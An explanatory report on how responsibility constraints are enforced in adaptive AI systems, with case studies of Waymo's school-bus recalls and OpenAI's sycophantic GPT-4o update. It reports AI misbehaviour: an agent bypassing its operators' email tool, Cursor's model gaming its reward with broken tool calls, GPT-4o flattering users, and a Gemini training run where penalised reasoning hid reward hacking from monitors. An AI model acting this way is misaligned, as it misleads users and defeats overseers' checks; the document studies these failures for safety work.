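# Design-time and run-time enforcement of responsibility constraints in adaptive AI systems

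## Three places to put a constraint on a system that learns

An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour changes after release. Examples include recommendation feeds that learn from clicks, self-driving cars that receive software updates and language-model assistants that store notes about past conversations. These systems have to respect traffic, discrimination and privacy law, as well as many less formal expectations. Unlike most products, they may do so at release and later stop, without anyone having decided on the change.

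The people who build and regulate systems that learn can constrain them in three broad ways. They can monitor what a system does and correct it afterwards, train it to prefer acceptable behaviour, or build the requirement into a step that every action must go through. Researchers in control engineering, computer security and machine learning worked on the problem separately, so the same idea often has several names.

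### What changes and what has to stay

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets behaviour change during use, so that the same input may produce a different result than before. Here the term also covers retraining, updates, stored memory and changes that a system makes to itself. This wider sense is more useful for enforcement because a requirement can fail just as easily after a developer's update as after the system's own learning.

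Retraining can be very frequent. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Software in the editor turns users' reactions into reward signals, and the company uses these to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The Commission's guidelines divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, but at Cursor these overlap, because one version serves users while the company builds the next. It therefore makes sense to define the two periods separately for each version. Design time is the period before a version starts operating, including its training and approval, and run time is the period in which it operates and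 its actions have effects.

Behaviour can also change while a model's weights stay the same. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies changes in the model, memory, tools and workflow of agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In one experiment, a coding agent went through three rounds of software tasks and distilled strategies from its own past attempts, without any retraining. Before those rounds, it refused 99.4% of the harmful requests in a test set. With the distilled strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

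An agent that can run code may also alter its own abilities. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that writes a helper function for sending email and so bypasses the email tool its operators control. They add that most agents in companies cannot yet run code without restrictions.

A responsibility constraint is a social, legal, ethical or safety requirement that a system must meet even as it changes, whatever else its developers optimise it for. For example, a self-driving car must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. A model that scores loan applicants must keep its error rates equal across groups. An AI office assistant must never send private data to a stranger.

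The first of these is already close to a rule that a machine could check. The second takes more work, because "fairness" has to become a number first. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, goes through the steps for a medical triage system: split the value into parts such as equal access and balanced errors, attach a measurement to each part, then set a limit. For errors the limit is

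|FNRᵢ − FNRⱼ| ≤ ε for every pair of groups i and j,

where FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of people who needed care and whom the system missed. The symbol ε stands for the largest gap that the institution will tolerate. Somebody has to choose it, and the mathematics offers no help with the choice.

### The three approaches

Checking after deployment means observing what a released system does and then correcting, recalling or penalising it. Its advantage is that it deals with how the system actually behaves among people, including problems nobody anticipated. The main worry is that correction comes only after the harm, and some harms, such as a leaked file, can't be undone by recording them. In *SARC*, a proposal for governing agents in regulated industries, Besanson (2026) complains that organisations often evaluate obligations only after the action is over.

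Putting values in the objective means encoding the constraint in the quantity that training maximises. The attraction is reach: a trained disposition can carry over to situations for which no one wrote a rule. The main worry is that the constraint becomes one consideration among several, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Basir's version of the method shows why. At each training step the developer changes the model's parameters θ according to

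θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + λ Σ ∇cᵢ(θ)).

Here L is the error on the main task, the cᵢ measure how far the model breaks each constraint, η sets the step size and λ sets how much the constraints count. The system can therefore trade constraint violations for better performance on the main task. If a forbidden action brings ten units of reward and the penalty for it is eight, a system that maximises the total will take the action. Raising the penalty to twelve prevents this, but the system will still take a forbidden action that brings fifteen. Besanson argues on similar grounds that finite penalties cannot in general replace hard limits at run time. Large language models do not maximise a total this neatly, but much the same conclusion applies to them. *Think Before You Act* (2026) says that *Constitutional AI*, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles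 during training, yields "probabilistic rather than deterministic compliance".

The reward may also fail to measure what its designers intended. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. The model then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues report that monitoring caught this shift to asking questions and that they changed the reward in response, using the first approach to repair the second.

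A structural constraint sits in the path that actions must take and blocks forbidden ones, whatever the learned part of the system selects. For the office assistant, this might be software between the agent and the mail server that drops any message to an unapproved address. Developers can retrain the model as often as they like without changing the barrier. The main worry is that the barrier depends on the quality of its rule and of the assumptions about the world behind it. If the rule overlooks some class of harmful actions, as Besanson concedes, auditors can check the system very thoroughly but against the wrong specification. And if the agent has a second way of sending mail, as in the example of the self-written helper function, messages can bypass the barrier.

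Structural constraints and checking after deployment both need a component that watches the running system. This component is a monitor if it only reports violations, and an enforcer if it can also stop or change actions.

In practice, developers mix these methods. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends combining penalties during training, which make learning more efficient, with hard filters during operation, which provide the safety.

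### When people fix a rule and when it acts

When people fix a rule is a separate question from when the rule acts on behaviour. Writers on the subject often combine the two by asking whether a constraint belongs at design time or at run time. For a structural constraint the answers usually differ, because people write the rule before release and it acts on each action during operation. Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, can therefore want responsibility "embedded at design time and enforced at execution time" without contradiction.

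| Approach | When people fix the rule | When the rule acts |
|---|---|---|
| Checking after deployment | Before release, or later in response to an incident | At run time, after the action; the correction often arrives with the next version |
| Values in the objective | At the design time of each version | During training; at run time only the learned tendency remains |
| Structural constraint | Usually at design time | At run time, before or during each action |

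The table describes typical cases, and some methods fall between the rows. *Think Before You Act* proposes inserting written rules into the text that a language model receives at every call. The rules are then present at run time, and an operator can change them overnight without retraining. However, Kaptein and colleagues point out that an instruction in a prompt makes violations less likely but does not block the action if the model violates it. Such an instruction is similar in strength to a trained preference, although it is added much later.

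The point at which people finalize a rule matters most for systems that change a lot. A rule written before release cannot mention a tool that the agent builds after release. A rule that people can rewrite at any time may keep up with the system, but its protection depends on who may rewrite it and how carefully.

### Requirements on one run and on many

Whether an enforcer can apply a constraint depends on the constraint's logical form. A run is one complete sequence of a system's actions. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happen in a run. Any run that violates the property has done so by some particular step, and nothing the system does afterwards can make the run acceptable. A ban on passing stopped school buses is a safety property, because a car breaks it at a definite moment and careful driving afterwards does not undo the violation.

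In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the security researcher Fred Schneider proved that an enforcer that sees only the steps of the current run, and can halt the program before a bad one, can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. His example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The enforcer starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads any file. The second state has no permitted transition for a send, so the enforcer halts the program when it attempts one. A rule against emailing outsiders after querying a confidential database has the same form. Neither step is objectionable alone, so the enforcer has to keep a record of the query to determine whether to allow the email.

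Equal error rates are a different kind of requirement. A lender may turn down some creditworthy applicants by mistake, as long as it does so at the same rate in each group, so one can't tell from a single refusal whether the lender meets the requirement. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies requirements on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. In one of its examples, a requirement that the average response time in each run be under one second can be checked run by run, but a requirement that the average over all runs be under one second can't, because a slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough.

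Whether a monitor can measure the gap between groups depends on what counts as one run. If a bank treats a year of lending as a single run, the gap in that year is a property of that run, and a monitor could in principle calculate it. An enforcer would still struggle to act on it, since the bank seldom finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Read literally, the private-data rule bans sending certain files to certain addresses, which makes it a safety property. If it is instead read as a ban on letting a stranger learn anything private, it is not a safety property, because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the system would have sent had the secret been different. Schneider notes that enforcers said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule that implies the absence of leaks. The ban on sending after reading is one such rule, and it also blocks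 many harmless messages. A rule that forbids every action would satisfy any safety property, but it would make the system useless.

This difference matters for systems that learn. If learning only narrows a system's behavior to some of the runs that were already possible, a safety property that held before still holds, because removing runs cannot add a bad one. Some requirements on many runs can fail after the same narrowing. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it meets the requirement that they not depend on the secret. If the program settles on always outputting the secret, it breaks the requirement, even though it could already do this before. A lending model could similarly drift away from equal error rates while each decision stays within the rules.

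### How strong a guarantee is

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes three levels of assurance that a robot will satisfy a constraint. The constraint is expressed as a function c of the robot's state, the command it receives and random disturbance, and is satisfied when c ≤ 0. At the strongest level, c ≤ 0 holds at every step. At the middle level, it holds with at least a stated probability p. At the weakest level, the designer encourages it, for instance by adding a penalty for violations to the objective, but doesn't guarantee how often it will hold.

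The weakest level of assurance is empirical evidence, where the developer tests the system and reports how often it failed. As Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, such tests can reveal failures but cannot show that there are none. Probabilistic guarantees can also be weaker than they sound. If each step has a 99.9% probability of avoiding a violation and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through a thousand steps without a violation is only about 37%.

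Every guarantee, even a certain one, also rests on assumptions. For a physical system, the most important is usually the environment model, which describes how the world responds to actions. A proof that a car can always stop in time assumes something about brakes and road surfaces, and if the model leaves out ice, the proof does not cover an icy road. For software agents, the weak point is more often the test that decides whether an action is forbidden. Besanson simulated a purchasing agent with 50 random seeds. With error-free tests, the enforcer let through no violations of hard constraints. When the simulation included test errors and enforcer failures, violations occurred and increased with the error rate. The conditions were artificial, chosen to isolate the mechanism, so the results do not estimate how often a real purchasing agent would fail.

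Relying on empirical evidence means assuming that the system in use still resembles the one tested. Adaptation puts that assumption in doubt. The 99.4% refusal rate in the experiment by Shao and colleagues was a sound measurement, but it no longer described the agent after three rounds of accumulated memory.

Not every constraint needs a strong guarantee. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation, such as a collision, would be catastrophic, because they require accurate models and make a system more cautious than necessary. It describes penalties as adequate when the constraint expresses a preference or the system can recover from a small violation.

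Researchers disagree about how far these matters can be settled in advance. Basir argues that only structural constraints survive continued learning and growth in scale, because penalties and later corrections leave unacceptable outcomes possible. Kaptein and colleagues argue that an agent's behavior depends so much on context that nobody can fully govern it at design time.

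## Correcting a fleet after deployment: Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. In the autumn of 2025 its cars began passing stopped school buses, and a year later regulators were still trying to determine whether the company had fixed the problem. The case is a good test of checking after deployment because the requirement is unusually clear. Under Texas law, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. Waymo also had practical advantages over most manufacturers because it owns all the cars and can replace their software itself.

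### The reports, the fix and the recall

Waymo's cars already had a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault began only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo had deployed the release broadly by mid-September.

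On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to students who were getting off. Media reports of the incident prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that the cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

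Most of the documented cases came from Austin, Texas, where the school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. By late November the district had counted 19 violations. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) cited that figure and asked what the company intended to do. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

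Waymo was already working on a repair. Its engineers had found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the rate of such events. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

On 20 November the Austin district's lawyer wrote that five violations had occurred since Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update. These are weak evidence about whether the update worked, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo refused, the district's transport director told School Transportation News in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The company believed that the update had already made its cars better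 than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, more than three weeks after it had finished installing the remedy. No car went back to a workshop. The filing added a formal record that the behaviour was a safety defect, a description of the remedy, and the date when installation was complete across the fleet.

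The violations continued. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. The transport director said there were "another two or three violations" after it. By mid-January the district had counted 24 in total.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a procedure for examining whether a recall remedy was adequate. In its summary, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" without giving a total, and says that most of those identified in its first investigation occurred after 17 November 2025. It will now assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents, but it has not concluded that the remedy failed. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That would be consistent with later changes having worked, but police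 and school districts can only cite violations that someone sees.

### The incident of 12 January 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and issues non-binding recommendations, has described one of the later violations in detail. The account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary, but it gives the sequence of events:

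1. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane next to it.
4. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance worker: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
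5. Another vehicle passed the bus.
6. The worker, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

Nobody crashed. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, although the trade magazine School Bus Fleet headlined its report *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The worker's answer was clearly wrong, but the design of the check matters too. The car was already doing what the law required when it sent the question. Answering "Yes" would have kept it where it was, but the worker answered "No", which released it. The human check could therefore remove the protection but not add any, and one wrong answer was enough to remove it.

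Remote assistance can still be useful, because a car that stops for every ambiguous object and never gets an answer would block the road, and people may well resolve most such cases correctly. But people who answer questions at run time also make mistakes, and a safety argument for the car has to include their error rate. NHTSA had anticipated this issue. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria by which either the software or a worker may decide that a car can proceed past a stopped school bus.

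The January incident also seems to involve a different fault from the one Waymo had repaired. The November update addressed cars that drove on to get out of the bus's way. In January, the car drove on after receiving false information about the bus's signals. Both faults produced the same illegal act, so repairing one did not rule it out.

A structural constraint would target the act. For example, it could keep the car stationary for as long as the cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever a remote worker replies. Formal driving rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety take a similar approach to keeping safe distances. But such a constraint depends on the cameras recognising the stop arm, and the car's query to the remote worker suggests that its software had not identified the stop arm with confidence.

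### How the cars change

Waymo's recall filings attribute changes in driving behaviour to dated software releases for the whole fleet, and do not describe cars learning individually on the road. On this account, a car that wrongly passes a stopped school bus will keep making the same mistake until engineers write and install a new version. The fleet is adaptive in the wider sense, because the same cars behave differently after each release.

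Waymo can change the maps and the conditions under which its cars may operate, as well as the software. NHTSA records that during a 2026 recall over flooded roads, the company updated its maps and tightened its weather limits while the permanent remedy was still in development.

Software updates make it harder to use a fleet's past driving as evidence of how it will behave. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, before the August release. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman argues that if the violations were an old problem, Waymo either missed them or failed to act on them, and if they were new, the earlier miles belonged to different software and did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which points to the second possibility.

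### The case for correcting a fleet

The school-bus fault is the kind of unanticipated failure that checking after deployment can find. Its two components were each reasonable, since cars should avoid blocking buses and better predictions of other drivers' behaviour should make driving safer. Together they produced illegal behaviour that no rule or test caught before release. Waymo's field monitoring picked up an event of this kind on 22 September, about a week after the broad deployment.

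Much of the detection came from outside Waymo, though. Koopman points out that most of the reports are from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports in Atlanta depended on bystanders. The Austin district had bought the cameras to catch human drivers. In a city without cameras, the same number of violations could have produced far fewer reports.

A second advantage is that one repair reaches every car. Waymo updated the whole affected fleet in under two weeks. Human drivers have to be corrected one at a time, with modest results. After Austin installed its cameras, illegal passes fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000. A correct software fix could in principle eliminate one kind of violation across a fleet. Updates can also spread mistakes, and the August release spread this fault.

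Large fleets also produce statistics that test tracks cannot. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). When the company announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer said the cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, Axios reported.

Both figures are Waymo's own observational comparisons of its cars with a human benchmark, so they depend on how well that benchmark matches the places and conditions in which the cars drive. But the differences are large, and the fleet has driven many miles. If the comparison is roughly right, replacing human drivers with these cars prevents many injuries.

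But crash figures are a poor measure of whether the cars obey the school-bus law. According to Waymo, none of the violations caused by the August fault led to a collision, so they add nothing to a count of injury crashes. A fleet could illegally pass every stopped school bus it met for months without changing that count. Any total over many millions of miles also combines many software versions, so a fault in the newest one has little effect on it.

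One commenter on Koopman's article asked whether cars that are worse in a few rare situations would be worth accepting if they save lives overall. This is a serious argument for allowing driverless cars, since it is hard to see why a few dozen violations should outweigh a large reduction in injuries. It is a weaker defence of the violations themselves, because Waymo could have kept its crash record while suspending service during school-bus hours or, as Koopman suggests, putting safety drivers in the cars.

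A fairer comparison would set Waymo's record with school buses against that of human drivers. Waymo claimed to be better than human drivers after the November update, while Koopman's rough calculation suggests that its record was perhaps ten times worse. Waymo's 24 violations are a tiny part of the thousands that Austin recorded in the same school year, but its cars are also a small part of the traffic, so the comparison should use violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In a letter of December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each vehicle.

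### The case against

The most obvious objection is that correction comes after the harm. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the November rollout, and Waymo links 12 citations to the fault in that period. In one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo notes that the systems for detecting and avoiding pedestrians were working throughout, which probably reduced the danger considerably. Still, a method that relies on failures to reveal faults is hard to defend when a failure could kill a child.

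Rare events are also slow to measure. Suppose that a repaired car still wrongly passes one stopped bus in every 1,000. If encounters are independent, the probability of seeing n encounters without a violation is

0.999ⁿ,

which does not fall below 5% until n reaches about 3,000. Engineers would therefore need around 3,000 clean encounters to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, and around 30,000 for one in 10,000. A four-hour test with seven buses comes nowhere near this. Strictly speaking, the count also has to start again whenever a release changes the relevant behaviour.

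The third problem is that a fix is a new and largely untried change. Waymo validated the November update before deploying it and then released it in stages. Staged release protects well against faults that show up quickly, but much less against a fault that appears once in several thousand encounters, because the first group of cars may finish its trial without meeting the situation that triggers it.

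Waymo says the fix ensures that the software no longer "prioritize[s]" keeping out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for a school bus. This description does not specify whether stopping became an absolute rule or only gained a higher rank among competing aims. If it only gained a higher rank, another aim could still outrank it in a situation that engineers have not yet seen, much as a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty in training.

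Recall law gives regulators some leverage, but mostly after the fact. NHTSA can demand information, and in a December 2025 letter it warned Waymo that failing to answer could bring penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Koopman argues that a human driver with dozens of school-bus violations would probably have lost their licence, and he proposes a points system that would force a fleet to stand down. Waymo, by contrast, maintains that recall procedures fit continuously updated software poorly. The company has a point, since its recall came after the repair and changed nothing in the cars. However, the recall also committed Waymo to a specific remedy and completion date, which allowed NHTSA to separate incidents before the fix from those after it.

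### Keeping cars off freeways

Waymo had a similar problem with freeway construction zones, but responded differently. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The company restricted freeway driving after each set of events. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo began installing a fix on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

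The fix did not prevent further incidents. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. A day later, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too.

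On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed its update for this problem on 6 November, so the recall again came after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no remedy and kept its cars off freeways as an interim measure.

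That measure is a crude structural constraint. The driving software does not need to recognise cones or rank one hazard against another, because the car never reaches a place where a freeway lane could be closed. The protection also survives any change to the driving software, provided that the maps identify freeways correctly and the route planner respects the limit. However, the measure also rules out every safe freeway trip, and it does nothing about construction zones on city streets. It would not help with hand-directed traffic either, since no map can show in advance where an officer will step into an intersection.

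The Austin school district had asked for a constraint of the same type, based on time instead of place. It would have been just as easy to state and check, but would have removed more than eight hours of service on each school day. The outcomes differed partly because the district could only make demands, whereas the California regulator controls Waymo's operating permit. The regulator's restriction remains in force until the company corrects the problem, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on the remedy.

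## Values in the training objective: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, made the model flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company withdrew the update within days. Unlike Waymo's engineers, who could look up the rule their cars had broken in Texas traffic law, OpenAI had no such law to consult.

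AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. It is hard to block with a filter, because "this is a great plan" can be honest praise or flattery depending on the plan. Developers can instead try to train it away by scoring candid answers higher than flattering ones. OpenAI's training already did this to some extent, until other changes to the training weakened the effect.

### How training combines several rewards

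OpenAI starts from a pre-trained base model, fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses and then applies reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates each one with several reward signals. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with OpenAI's published rules, and whether users like it. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

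To compare two responses, the training process has to turn these ratings into a single number. OpenAI mentions the relative weighting of the signals but gives no formula. The simplest one is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1.

Here rᵢ is the response's rating on signal i, and wᵢ is that signal's weight. Once the weighted ratings are added together, a point for accuracy counts as much as a point for popularity.

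Because the weights are relative, adding a new signal weakens the old ones even if nobody changes their weights. For example, if the main signal has three of the four units of total weight, adding a signal worth one unit cuts the main signal's share from 75% to 60%.

### What OpenAI changed

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

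But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It is less sure about memory, which made sycophancy worse in some cases but was not shown to do so broadly. The company called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment separating the changes, so the new signal is a plausible but unproven cause.

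OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, attributes it to too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how somebody feels just after reading an answer. A person told that a weak business plan is brilliant may be delighted that day but much less pleased a year later. OpenAI said it would in future heavily weight long-term satisfaction, which is probably closer to what the company wants to measure, although it would still be one signal among several.

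### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw, and it can give either of two answers.

| Answer | Main signal | User approval |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

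The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once w exceeds one third. At w = 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. At w = 0.4, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. Each signal's scores for the two answers are the same in both cases, and the main signal still has the larger weight. The margins are small, but reinforcement learning repeatedly pushes the model towards the higher score, so a lead of a few hundredths can have a large effect on its behaviour.

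The threshold also varies from prompt to prompt. If the candid answer leads by a on the main signal and the flattering one leads by b on approval, flattery wins when

w > a / (a + b).

For the business plan, a is 0.2 and b is 0.4. For a question about the date of a battle, flattery gains almost no approval, so b is close to zero and candour scores higher at nearly any weight. For someone's first novel, b might be 0.8, which lowers the threshold to 0.2. A model trained with w = 0.3 would then be candid about the business plan and flattering about the novel. Its average results could look fine, because flattery gains little approval on most prompts.

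A hard constraint, by contrast, could exclude every answer scoring below 0.7 on the main signal, leaving the system to pick the best of the rest. The flattering answer would be excluded before its approval was counted, so it would lose even at w = 1. Weighted training maximizes R over all responses, while a constrained system maximizes R only over responses y with c(y) ≤ 0, where c measures the violation. A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty, but no value of R can make an excluded response eligible.

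For a value like candour, though, much of this advantage may not hold in practice. The scores of 0.8 and 0.6 have to come from a test, and for candour that test will probably be another trained model. A flattering answer that this model wrongly scores at 0.71 will pass. If developers also train against the test, the training will tend to produce such answers.

### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
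|---|---|
| 11 April | OpenAI publishes a new version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave |
| 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| 25 April | The release is complete |
| 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended; late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation |
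| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

OpenAI's rollback was much faster than Waymo's repair, which took eight weeks from the first known event. OpenAI could return to an earlier version with known behaviour, whereas Waymo had to write and test a new fix. According to OpenAI, the change to the system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, which gave the company some time to complete the rollback.

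Still, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and some may have acted on bad advice before the rollback.

### Why the checks did not stop the release

The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published two weeks before the release has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which says that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". The model should act as a firm sounding board when people want a critique of their work. In one example, warmly praising a haiku without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables counts as a violation.

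For factual questions, the Spec requires that the facts in an answer not depend on how the user phrases the question. Like equal error rates, this requirement applies across several runs, so a tester has to ask the same question at least twice, with and without an opinion attached, and compare the answers.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and a sycophantic model mainly harms well-meaning ones.

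The A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new model, also came out well. But OpenAI judged them partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. If flattery earns approval in training, it will also earn approval in the test. When a developer tests a model on the same measure it was trained on, a good result mostly shows that the training improved that measure.

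Expert testers talk to each new model before release. Some said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI chose to rely on good quantitative results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

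Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* is harsher, arguing that OpenAI released the update despite recognised issues and contrasting the release with the Model Spec and the company's public promise of "rigorous measurement". The criticism is fair on measurement, since OpenAI had published a rule and did not check whether the new version followed it. It is less clear that the company knowingly released a sycophantic model, because by its own account the testers had noticed something but had not identified it.

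OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative. This means that avoiding sycophancy is enforced partly outside the training objective. A version that fails the test stays unreleased no matter how much users like it, so the test resembles a hard constraint, but one that applies to whole versions of the model rather than individual answers.

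### A penalty that hid the behaviour

The training process has to detect an unwanted behaviour to penalise it, so a model can avoid the penalty by making the behaviour harder to detect.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, section 3.4.5.2) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

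If the number of hacks grew in proportion to those solution features, silent hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though it comes from one small run and one comparison.

The result also matters for checking after deployment, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on that reasoning being informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Some models may be especially able to hide things in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's figures and adds that in October 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher than all current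 models on a test of how well a model can control its written reasoning.

### Models that learn to please the grader

In the GPT-4o case, the reward favoured the wrong answer, so a better reward should have helped. A different problem can arise even when the reward is right. A model may behave honestly because it has learned that its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards honesty. As long as the grader does so, nobody can tell such a model from an honest one by its behaviour.

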